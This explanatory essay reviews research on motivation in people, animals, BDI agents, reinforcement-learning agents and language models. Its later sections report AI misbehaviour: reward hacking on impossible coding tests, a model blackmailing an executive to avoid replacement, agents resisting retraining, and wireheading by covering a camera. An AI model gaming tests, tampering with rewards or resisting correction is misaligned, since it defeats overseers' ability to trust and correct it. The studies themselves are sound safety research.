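Other work in this tradition now includes desire explicitly. *Born to act* puts a "raw desire" at the top of a hierarchy of inferences, roughly a preference for existing as the particular individual one is. This is meant to fill a gap in the theory, which does not otherwise explain why two agents in similar bodily states, with the same basic priors and the same opportunities, still choose differently. But unless researchers can measure raw desire independently of the agents' choices, citing it adds little to the observation that they chose differently.

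### Is a need for competence a cause or a label?

Psychologists define the need for competence as a motivation to experience mastery and success. They use it to explain why monkeys work at puzzles and why people study a subject for years without any obvious reward. In *Response to the critiques (and encouragements) on our critique of motivation constructs*, Murayama and Jach (2025) say their criticism is aimed at motives that psychologists treat as black boxes, and they call for work on the computations that produce motivated behaviour.

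Murayama and Jach don't think it is circular to explain behaviour by motives. If a monkey works at puzzles because it needs to feel competent, we can predict that it will also explore an unfamiliar cage, so the motive does more than redescribe the puzzle-solving. But it doesn't explain how the behaviour comes about. We wanted to know what makes a person act, and we answered with something inside the person that makes them act. We could explain that with another such thing, and so on without end. Murayama and Jach call this the problem of the motivational homunculus, or little agent inside the agent.

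They show how to open the box with a model in which information itself is a reward. Applied to somebody learning to bake, it has five steps:

1. The baker's loaves keep coming out flat, and the baker notices not knowing why.
2. The baker's brain estimates how rewarding the answer would be, usually without the baker being aware of it.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the baker looks for the answer.
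4. Finding it is rewarding, which raises the value of similar information.
5. The answer reveals new gaps, such as how different flours behave, and the process starts again.

No part of this model represents a need for competence, but a baker who worked this way would seem determined to master breadmaking. Murayama and Jach think people notice such a pattern in behaviour and feelings and call it a motive. On their view, the motive is a label for the pattern the process produces and does not help cause it.

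The model also separates why people explore from why they stay with a subject for years, while an explanation based on a need for competence combines the two. In the model, people explore because information is rewarding, and they stay because each answer raises new questions. Someone who takes up many hobbies and soon drops them might therefore enjoy finding things out as much as anyone, but rarely notice what else there is to learn. If we explained this by a weak need for competence, we wouldn't know which part of the process to look at.

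But a motive remains in the model, because the baker has to be motivated to seek rewarding information. Murayama and Jach accept this and suggest breaking that motive down further, for example by asking whether novelty or the removal of uncertainty provides the reward. Eventually the parts should be so simple that few people would call them motives, such as the tendency to look at something that suddenly appears. They also warn that anyone can make a model reproduce a behaviour by adding a bonus for it to the model's reward. This warning applies to the bonus that Keramati and Gutkin gave to tasty food, and also to the baker until someone explains why information is rewarding.

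### Does unpacking a motive stop it from being a cause?

Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, accepts that psychologists should look for the processes behind motives, but argues that motives can still be causes once those processes are found. Scarantino counts one thing as a cause of another if changing the first is an effective way to change the second. Making an animal thirsty changes how much it drinks, and this stays true after we learn which neurons are involved. Likewise, if changing people's need for competence changes how much they explore, the need is a cause of exploration, even if it consists entirely of reward learning.

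Scarantino also objects that if a lower-level explanation always displaced a higher-level one, the firing of neurons would displace the baker's reward calculations, and chemistry would displace the firing of neurons. Only subatomic events would cause anything, so Murayama and Jach could no longer treat their own computations as causes, any more than motives.

This is a strong argument against any general rule that unpacked states aren't causes. Murayama and Jach also say that higher-level explanations aren't wrong and serve a different purpose, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. It is harder to establish whether anyone can change the need for competence in particular. An experimenter can change an animal's thirst by withholding water. But if a programme raises pupils' self-esteem and their exam results improve, we don't know whether it changed their need for competence at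 all. As Murayama and Jach note, nobody has specified what that need consists of, so we can't tell whether self-esteem is part of it or a separate influence.

Scarantino has a related doubt about the need for competence, which is supposed to explain both a student trying out university subjects and a rat exploring a maze. The mechanisms are probably very different. Chemists kept the everyday concept of water because samples of water have a common composition that supports general laws, whereas air is too mixed for that. The need for competence may be more like air, grouping unlike things together. If so, we should drop it, but we could keep other motives that don't have this fault.

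According to one published commentary on the original critique, many theories of motivation already describe specific mechanisms, so a few vague concepts don't show a problem with the whole field. Murayama and Jach maintain that this earlier work was not sufficient. Their example in the critique is expectancy-value theory, which explains effort by how likely people think they are to succeed and how much they value success. The theory lists many influences on what people value, including their beliefs and past feelings, but doesn't describe how these lead someone to adopt one goal rather than another.

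### Feelings without goals

Research on self-control has faced a similar regress. Early models described how attention keeps people on a task, but not how the brain knows when to apply it. In later models, the brain monitors itself for errors, which are departures from a goal. Shenhav argues that this leaves the choice of goal unexplained, and calls this the "homungoalus" problem. For example, someone writing a grant application could choose to answer the phone, eat or go to the gym instead. A fixed ranking of goals wouldn't explain the choice, because people sometimes put up with hunger and pain for social goals.

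Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis tries to solve this by removing goals from the explanation. Affect here means feeling, including feelings close to neutral. On this hypothesis, every situation that a person perceives, remembers or imagines comes with some affect, and people act so as to move towards situations that they expect to feel better and away from those that they expect to feel worse. Hadi breaks this down into three inferences, which we can apply to the bakery:

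1. **State:** what is out there, given what the senses report? There is bread on the left, and the train leaves in ten minutes.
2. **Affordance:** what could I do, and what would happen? Going in would probably lead to eating a roll, and might lead to missing the train.
3. **Affect:** how would each outcome feel? The roll would feel good to a hungry person, and missing the train would feel bad.

Shenhav accepted this summary but added that people needn't work out a complete map of the possibilities. Each outcome can pull directly on the actions that would make it more or less likely. These pulls compete only when the actions conflict, so a person can drink coffee and hold a conversation at the same time.

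The grant writer keeps writing as long as missing the deadline seems likely and unpleasant. Once the draft is nearly finished, missing the deadline seems less likely and lunch becomes more attractive. An observer would say that the writer had switched goals, but for Shenhav the goals only summarize which feelings were strongest. Carruthers also treats anticipated pleasure as part of desire, but he keeps intentions as a separate step.

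The hypothesis can also explain why people continue with things they aren't enjoying. Few people at a dull talk are actively planning to stay, but if one of them considers walking out while the speaker is mid-sentence, the thought immediately feels terrible. Shenhav's laboratory calls this an affective cliff. In one of its studies, people listed their goals for the coming day and rated how they would feel about the results of completing or not completing each one. The bad feelings they expected from not completing a goal predicted what they pursued better than the good feelings they expected from completing it. This supports the link between anticipated feeling and action. But the participants began by listing goals, so the study doesn't show that people can act without goals.

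Brain imaging gives weaker support. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* found that the circuits that predicted people's behaviour also predicted their feelings, and describes this as consistent with the idea that people act to bring about feelings they anticipate. But we would also expect this result if the brain calculated value without feeling, and that value then produced both the feeling and the action.

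### One representation for impulse and plan

A more specific prediction of Shenhav's hypothesis is that automatic responses to cues and planned action should use the same representation of the outcome if anticipated feeling drives both. Many neuroscientists think that separate systems drive them. Researchers could test the prediction by training a program to recognise the brain activity that occurs when a cue for sugar triggers approach, then checking whether it also recognises the activity that occurs when someone plans how to get sugar.

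Some results from rats seem hard to reconcile with this prediction. Balleine's rats, trained hungry and tested full, kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. If a single representation of the food controlled both actions, losing their hunger should have weakened both at once. Shenhav could answer that outcomes affect us less when they seem further away, and food is further away at the lever than at the flap. Byrnes explains the results similarly. Shenhav could also say that pressing the lever had become a habit, since the hypothesis isn't meant to cover habits that no longer depend on value. But that would make the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could then call any action a habit if feelings failed to predict it.

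Addiction is harder for the hypothesis to explain. An addict may want a drug without expecting to enjoy it. Shenhav suggests that addicts may act to avoid the bad feeling of an unsatisfied craving, or because they don't feel bad enough about the distant consequences. But if the distress comes only when something blocks the craving, as Carruthers proposed in his abandoned draft, then the craving comes first and feeling can't be its source. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know whether addicts, when they begin to seek the drug, already expect to feel bad.

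### Is this reinforcement learning under another name?

When Shenhav presented the hypothesis in March 2026, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked why a researcher in reinforcement learning couldn't just say that the goal is to maximise affect. According to Hadi, Shenhav partly agreed. The hypothesis isn't a radical change for anyone who already believes that people maximise a single kind of value.

Shenhav does see a difference in how the agent chooses. In reinforcement learning as usually practised, the agent has a fixed goal and learns in advance how valuable each action is in each situation. Shenhav calls this a problem of omniscience, because nobody could have learned such values for everything that happens in a day. A person following affect compares only the few outcomes that come to mind, acts, and looks again a moment later. Some self-driving cars plan in a similar way, repeatedly predicting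 a short stretch of road. Cao asked whether people would instead need to know every possible outcome. Shenhav replied that they need only the ones that perception makes available at the time.

This differs from the methods that store a value for every action, but the hypothesis still belongs to reinforcement learning, because an agent can learn from reward and also plan a few steps ahead with a world model. The claim that feeling itself is the value that drives action is more distinctive, because researchers can look for signs of feeling in people's reports and bodily responses before they choose. Without such measures, "affect" would only be a new word for whatever the person went on to pursue. Shenhav cites studies in which these measures predicted choices better than the objective size of a reward did.

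The hypothesis also leaves open how outcomes come to be associated with feelings. Shenhav lists this among the unanswered questions, along with whether people try to feel as good as possible or to keep their feelings near a preferred level. With the salt lever, for example, saying that the rats expected salt to feel good once they were short of sodium describes how they changed but doesn't explain how the shortage changed them.

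### What each proposal removes

The usual route from smell to action runs through percept, evaluation, motivational state, choice and movement. None of these proposals removes the percept or the movement, and the two versions of predictive processing differ enough to list separately:

| Proposal | What it removes | What it keeps under another name |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing with optimistic priors | Evaluation and desire as separate states | Desire, as a prediction that resists evidence, and its strength, as precision |
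| Predictive processing with expected free energy | Reward as a separate quantity | Desire, as preferred outcomes, and evaluation, as risk |
| The critique of high-level motives | Broad motives as the starting point of behaviour | Evaluation, as the expected reward of information, and a narrower motive to seek it |
| The affective gradient hypothesis | Goals as causes, and any value apart from feeling | Evaluation, as affect, and the motivational state, as the pull of expected feelings |

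Evaluation is the element of desire that most clearly remains in these accounts. Even with optimistic priors, where evaluation is hardest to find, the agent has to treat an empty stomach as an error to correct, not as information to accept. Each account also has to include hunger somewhere to explain why the same smell moves one passer-by and not the other. Hunger could raise the precision of a prediction, change which outcomes a person prefers, or make a roll seem more pleasant. The bakery table above simply assumed the preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A theory without any desires would have to explain how an empty stomach changes one probability into the other.

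## What turns input into goals in agents built with an explicit goal or reward?

The designer of an artificial agent can choose what motivates it. For example, a programmer can write a rule that gives a robot the goal of recharging when its battery runs low. Designers have also built agents that start with no goals and learn from a reward, and these sometimes pursue something the designer didn't intend.

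### Desires written in advance

The belief-desire-intention design, or BDI, builds something like the Humean theory into software. It adds intentions as a third kind of state, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that they can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard loop. In a robot that delivers bread, it might run like this:

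1. The battery sensor reads 15 per cent. This is the percept.
2. A belief revision function adds the reading to the robot's beliefs and removes any belief that conflicts with it, such as the belief that the battery is half full.
3. An option generation function takes the new beliefs and the robot's current intentions and produces desires. The robot now has two, to recharge and to take a loaf to the station.
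4. A filter selects the desires that the robot will pursue, and these become its intentions. Desires may conflict but intentions may not, so the robot drops the delivery for now.
5. The robot picks a plan for reaching the charger and carries it out.

The third step is where information turns into motivation. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) writes it as a function from beliefs (B) and intentions (I) to desires (D):

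wish: B × I → D

The paper adds that the desires may also depend on the agent's "innate motives", but the formula has no separate place for them, so somebody has to build them into the function. For example, a low battery makes the robot want to recharge only because a programmer connected the two.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) shows how programmers do this in practice. Its agents have a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a list of actions or subgoals. A plan becomes an option when its trigger occurs and its precondition holds. The paper describes an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, that had one agent for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can arrive on time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the designers had already decided that fuel mattered and gave the agents plans for only the most fuel-efficient routes.

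Handwritten desires can make an agent easier to change. When programmers replaced older rules with plans of this kind in an air-combat simulation, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. The desires are also more than labels for behaviour, because anyone can read or delete them before the robot moves. Differences in two robots' beliefs about their batteries can explain why one heads for the charger while the other carries on. But the design handles novelty badly. The bread robot could pass a new type of charger every day and never form a desire to use it, because no one had written a plan for it.

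Machine learning could in principle fill this gap, but researchers have mostly used it for other steps in the loop. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. In 81 of them, machine learning helped to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. None used it explicitly to generate options. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that designers want this step to be reliable, and a language model might invent an irrelevant goal. They also note that many newer agents generate options implicitly, somewhere inside a network that turns input into action.

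### Asking a language model what an agent wants

*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of Chinese social media, makes the step from perception to motive explicit. It gives each simulated user a chain of separate calls to a small language model. The first call updates the user's beliefs, which include opinions about the event in the news and levels of six emotions, such as anger and fear. The second takes those beliefs and whatever the user has just seen, and returns a list of motives, each with one of five intensity labels from "very low" to "very high". The third chooses an action, such as a repost or a long comment, and writes the text. A user who is angry and strongly against someone in the news tends to get a high label for emotional venting, and then posts something short and heated.

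This approach handles differences between agents well, since the same post can lead to curiosity in one user and a wish for justice in another. It is less suited to producing new motives, because the model selects from a list of candidates that the designers wrote for each type of user, drawing on a theory of why people use media. Some of the beliefs are also nearly motives already. A user of the "cathartic venting" type starts out believing that "the harsher the words, the more satisfying it feels", which is close to wanting to write harsh words.

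The team removed one part of the system at a time and compared the results with real posts about a controversy over a luxury earring. They used keywords to sort posts into rational, irrational and neutral, then scored how closely the simulated mix matched the real one. The full system scored 0.79. Without the motive step, it scored 0.68, the lowest of all the versions, and the average sentiment of its posts was also furthest from the real average. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues conclude that motives drive the irrational posts, because without them the model defaults to neutral text.

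That is reasonable evidence that the list of motives affects what the model writes. But the comparison covers only one event, and removing the step also removes the words "emotional venting" from the model's instructions. Those words alone might make its posts angrier. A better test would keep the step but give each user the motives of another user chosen at random. If the posts then matched real ones as poorly as they do without the step, the link between a user's beliefs and motives would explain the improvement. If the match hardly changed, the wording would be enough to explain it.

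The team did change the users' beliefs directly, by restarting the simulation from a saved point and giving users a more analytical outlook. When every user had it, the share of negative emotion fell from 0.84 to 0.57. Giving every user a more empathetic outlook instead raised it slightly, to 0.88. So changing beliefs at the start of the chain does affect behaviour at the end, although these experiments don't isolate the motives in between.

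### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward instead of a list of motives, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. Many agents trained this way never receive the reward as an input. A game-playing network, for example, receives the pixels on the screen and produces a move, and once training is over the designer can switch the reward off without changing the network's moves. The reward therefore shapes the agent's behaviour without necessarily being what the agent pursues.

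Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the difference with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

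Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either. Going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably.

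Two of their other experiments produced different substitute goals. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour and not the shape. In the other, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

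It is less clear that these agents have goals in any strong sense. To decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path through a level. One treats the path as an attempt to earn some reward, averaging over many possible rewards. The other treats it as the output of a device that isn't trying to achieve anything. If the first makes the path more probable, the agent counts as goal-directed. This tests only behaviour, so an agent can pass without having an internal state that corresponds to the goal. Saying that an agent "goes right" does more than relabel its behaviour, because it predicts what the agent will do in levels it has never seen, but it doesn't explain how the pixels produce that tendency.

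The agent's network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates value and helps to train the actor. In the one examination of the network's internals that the paper reports, the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, whereas the critic had learned to value a location. If we looked for this agent's desire in whatever it evaluates as good, we would find something slightly different from what drives its actions.

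A later paper with a similar title, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found the same failure. It also found that spreading coins over just the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin matters to an agent with the standard training. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent got the coin 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a program that just moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it reached the far wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

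Armstrong and colleagues were testing their own company's method. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and came up with two guesses about what the reward had been for, in effect going right and getting the coin. A person then looked at a picture illustrating each guess and chose the coin. After further practice with that guess as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued both guesses at once and got the coin in 65.4 per cent. This is an improvement, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins and, unlike the standard agent, it had practised on the new kind of level. The agent could identify the candidates, but the old rewards fitted both, so the choice between them had to come from outside the agent.

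### How a planning agent comes to want things

The CoinRun agent reacts to the screen without explicit planning. Steven Byrnes is more interested in agents that plan, because he thinks human intelligence works that way. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that learns a world model and learns to predict how much reward different situations will bring. It then carries out the plan it predicts will bring the most reward. The agent can only predict what a hypothetical plan would earn, and has to act to learn the actual reward.

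Byrnes suggests thinking of this system as an agent with desires plus a small demon that edits them. The agent begins with no desires. Whenever it gets a reward, the demon compares the reward with how desirable the agent rated the situation. Suppose the agent rates a shortcut through the park at 10, and taking it brings a reward of −5. If the demon moves the rating a fifth of the way toward the reward each time, the rating drops from 10 to 7, then to 4.6, and eventually gets close to −5.

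The demon stands for the learning rule, which has no concept of parks. It only changes the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward came. Thought assessors in the brain are supposed to attach feelings to learned concepts in the same way. The method can produce desires for new things, because any concept in the world model can gain a rating. It can also produce conflicting desires.

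The agent and the demon together form a system for getting reward. But when the agent plans, it aims for the things it has learned to rate highly, such as the park or a charged battery, and these usually don't include the reward signal. So Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to assume that a planning agent is trying to maximise its reward.

A clever agent might still learn that all these good things raise a number in its memory. Byrnes gives two reasons why it needn't start to want the number. First, learning tends to favour whatever came just before the unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late. Second, learning stops once the agent predicts a reward correctly, as in the example of the light and the food. A child discovers early that eating sweets is good. Years later, the child may learn that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, but by then the sweets bring no surprise,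 so there is no prediction error to make the signals attractive.

This is a good argument that wanting reward isn't inevitable, but whether it holds depends on what the agent has experienced. If an agent once changed its own reward signal by accident, it would get a large, unexpected reward while thinking about what it had just done, and would learn to find tampering highly desirable. An agent that predicted rewards accurately enough might not need the accident, because its predictions would already include the effect of tampering. Byrnes accepts that agents may acquire some desire for reward, as people have some desire to feel good, but he expects them to weigh it against other things they care about.

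### A clean floor or a clean picture

Tampering with one's own reward signal is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. Whether an agent has reason to do it depends on what it is planning to achieve.

Imagine two cleaning robots in a room with ten dirty spots. They have the same camera and the same accurate world model, and both prefer plans that lose fewer points. The first robot loses a point for each spot its camera will show after the plan, and the second loses a point for each spot that will remain in the room, according to its world model. Both also lose points for effort.

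| Plan | Spots on camera | Spots in room | Effort | Score for the picture | Score for the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Clean the floor | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −11 |

The first robot covers its camera and the second cleans the floor. Neither is mistaken, and both predict that covering the camera will leave the room dirty, but the first robot's goal is only a clean picture. If its goal were a high reward signal, it would have the same sort of reason to change the signal. People usually worry about this reward-signal version of the problem.

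The second robot will avoid covering its camera only if it judges that plan by what it believes *now* about the dirt. If it judged the plan by what it would believe afterwards, it might cover the camera so that it would believe the room was clean. Byrnes's compassion circuit raises a similar question about wanting a friend to be happy.

It is hard to train a robot to be the second kind and not the first, because the two behave identically and earn identical rewards as long as the robot can't cover the camera. Training can't separate the goal of a clean floor from the goal of a clean picture if the two always go together, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun. The researchers could separate those by moving the coin. Here they would have to let the robot cover its camera and make sure it earned nothing for doing so, which requires a measure of dirt that doesn't come from the camera.

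Caring about the world also gives an agent a reason for a different kind of tampering, which is interfering with its own training. If the second robot understood that further training might make it stop caring about dirt, it could expect the room to get dirtier, and so would have a reason to prevent the training. Byrnes thinks planning agents will tend to do this by default. He wouldn't mind if his taste changed from chocolate to strawberry ice cream, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He suggests making the agent approve of being corrected, either by choosing rewards very well or by finding the right concept in its world model and setting by hand how desirable the agent finds it, but he offers no worked-out method for either.

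### Searching with a low battery

None of these agents has anything much like hunger, which changes what an animal wants without changing what it has learned. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tried to add it in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*. In their simulation, four agents search a building for a hidden radio transmitter and finish when they can locate it to within half a metre. Each agent learns the value of different moves by temporal-difference learning, to which the researchers added a motivational gate and a response to cues.

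The gate depends on the battery and the clock:

M = 0.4 × (fraction of battery used) + 0.4 × (fraction of mission time used)

M starts at zero. When an agent has used 80 per cent of its battery and 75 per cent of its time, M is 0.62. Each step then reduces the agent's reward by 0.6 × M, or about 0.37. This is small compared with the reward of 100 for finishing, but it adds up if the agent wanders. A higher M also makes the agent's choices less random.

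The cues are doorways, which tend to lead to a clear signal from the transmitter, and areas without GPS, where the agents lose track of their own position. The agents learn how strongly to respond to these cues, but the researchers chose which places counted as cues and gave a reward of 8 for entering a doorway from a place with a poor signal and −8 for entering an area without GPS. They also fixed the direction of the response, so any value an agent learned would make doorways more attractive and areas without GPS less attractive. The salt lever, by contrast, could change from repellent to attractive when the rat's body changed.

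Both additions sped up learning. After 100 rounds of training, agents with the gate were already heading towards the transmitter, while agents without it still wandered. After 1,200 rounds, both groups took direct routes without collisions, so the gate made little visible difference to their final routes. The cue response had a more lasting effect. After training, agents without it still brushed the edge of an area without GPS, while agents with it kept well clear. The version that learned fastest combined the gate and the cue response with planning, and its performance settled after about 200 rounds. All these results come from a single simulated building with the transmitter always in the same place, so they don't show how well the agents would do elsewhere.

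The gate works more like general urgency than like hunger, which is what Shan and colleagues compare it to. The agents store the value of each move by position alone, so a doorway has the same learned value whether the battery is full or nearly flat. A low battery makes an agent more likely to choose the move it already rates highest, but doesn't change which move that is. Hunger makes food in particular more attractive. To get that effect, the designers would have to let the battery level change the value of particular things, such as a charging point, which this building doesn't have.

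## What lies between input and choice in a language model?

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and the model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Developers first train the model to predict human-written text, then to answer as a helpful assistant. They don't give it a list of desires, and it has no battery to keep charged, yet models built this way consistently choose some tasks over others and sometimes cheat when a task is going badly. Researchers with access to a model can read every number in its layers, so they can look for whatever comes between the prompt and the choice.

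### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They reasoned that a model has to represent emotions to predict text well, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The model might then use the same representations when it writes as the assistant.

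The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding", and found a pattern of activity for each one in four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. Each had a character who felt the emotion, but the model wasn't allowed to use the word or its synonyms.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the fiftieth token onwards, when the emotion should be clear.
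3. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that goes with that emotion.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in unemotional conversations.

Suppose the activity were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for "calm" stories and (2, 2) for all stories. The "calm" vector would be the difference, (1, −1). Activity of (5, 2) would score 5 − 2 = 3 on this vector, and activity of (2, 5) would score −3. Real emotion vectors contain many more numbers but work in roughly the same way.

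A vector might respond only to emotional words. To check this, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who mentions taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activity just before the reply increased on the "afraid" vector and decreased on the "calm" one, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

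In another version, the user feels great and asks for help getting more of the drug. The early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the larger dose activated the "terrified" vector more strongly. The user expressed no fear, so this activity probably reflects the danger of the dose. In the terms of the bakery example, the early layers seem to hold something like a percept, and the later layers something more like an evaluation.

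The evaluation is also present before the reply begins. Across eight test messages, the emotion vectors' activity during the reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity just before it, but at only 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message. We would expect a motivational state to have this timing.

### From "blissful" to a preferred task

To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer. They used all 4,032 possible pairs, counting each order separately, and turned the answers into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the standard Elo scale, an activity rated *d* points above another wins with this probability:

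P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

"Be trusted with something important to someone" got a rating of 2465, formatting data into tables got 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people got 583.

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each vector was active while the model processed the words for that activity. The activation of some vectors closely tracked the ratings. To test whether the vectors also influenced the ratings, the researchers used activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activations to see how its output changes. They added a vector while the model processed the words for half of the activities, then repeated the comparisons.

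| Vector | Correlation with rating | Average change when added | An even choice becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blissful" | 0.71 | +212 points | 77% |
| "Hostile" | −0.74 | −303 points | 15% |

When the researchers steered with 35 of the 171 vectors, the size of each vector's effect on the ratings correlated at 0.85 with how well it had matched the ratings beforehand. With 171 vectors and only 64 activities, a few might match the ratings by luck, but such a strong correlation would be very unlikely if the matches were accidental.

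The effect was moderate, although the added vectors were large, each half the size of the model's average activity in those layers. Adding "blissful" moved ratings by only about a ninth of the gap between the ratings for defrauding the elderly and being trusted.

Steering might also have changed how the model represented the activity. If we add hostility to the words "format data into tables", they may come to represent something nastier than formatting. The rating would then fall because the percept had changed, even if the model still evaluated formatting the same way. The experiment with cinnamon buns and cedar had a similar ambiguity.

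These are also stated preferences. The model picked a letter, A or B, and never had to do any of the activities.

### Desperation and cheating

The same study also asked the model to write code for seven tasks that no honest solution could complete. One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the best ordinary method. But the lists in the tests all rose by equal steps, so a short formula could give their sums. A program can pass the tests by checking whether the first few numbers rise by equal steps and, if they do, applying the formula to the whole list. Such a program gives wrong answers for lists that start regularly and become irregular later. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing what the task was for.

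In one transcript, activity on the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a hack had passed the tests. When the researchers steered the model by subtracting this vector at a tenth of the average activity, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time across the seven tasks. When they added the vector at the same strength, it cheated about 70 per cent of the time. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. The model cheated about 65 per cent of the time when they subtracted it and about 10 per cent when they added it.

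The model cheated on the adding task 30 per cent of the time without steering, and never when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at half that strength. This suggests that the vector's ordinary activity contributes to cheating, although subtracting a vector can also push activity below its usual level, not just cancel it.

Adding the desperation vector can change what the model does without making its writing sound desperate. In the researchers' example, the model's reasoning was composed, but it still cheated. Reducing "calm" did show in the text, which included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

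In another test, the model played an email assistant at a company and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the test so often that it blackmailed no one. The earlier version blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and fell to zero when they added "calm".

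Valence alone doesn't explain these results, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. A small amount of "angry" made it more common, but with larger amounts the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. If these vectors work as motivational states, they do more than mark things as good or bad.

### A state that doesn't last

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state in the assistant like hunger that continues all morning, or sadness after terrible news that persists while a person reads a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If the assistant tells a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions. The researchers found one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, but neither was specific to the assistant.

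They also looked directly for a lasting state. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker hid an emotion or had no occasion to show it, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. Depending on the kind of dialogue, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion in them, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

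These methods could have missed some form of lasting state. But the model may not need one, because it can look back at the earlier text each time it produces a token. Whenever they passed a bakery, a person who couldn't feel hunger could similarly check when they last ate.

All of these results come from one model, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. The tests of cheating and blackmail measured behaviour, but in situations designed to provoke it. The link between pleasant feelings and preferences is closer to ordinary wanting, but the evidence for it is mostly the model's stated choices.

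### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Besides feelings, another candidate is value, in the technical sense of expected future reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for it in models answering questions, mostly in mathematics. A right answer counted as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0. The researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict this reward from the activity in one layer. The probe learned by the temporal-difference method, with the reward coming only at the end of the answer.

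They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the least weight. The probe could lose about 99 per cent of them and still predict roughly as well, even before the model had written any of its answer. They call the positions in the layer that supply the remaining inputs "value neurons".

The predictions are better than chance but not very accurate. Given one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the value neurons rank them correctly 67 per cent of the time on average, across four models and two sets of questions. Comparing question lengths alone works 62 per cent of the time, so the value neurons may partly reflect how hard a question looks. Their accuracy rises to over 80 per cent once the answer is complete.

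Disabling value neurons had a dramatic effect. The researchers tested a model that normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and set the activity of the top 1 per cent of neurons in a single layer to zero:

| Layer | Value neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
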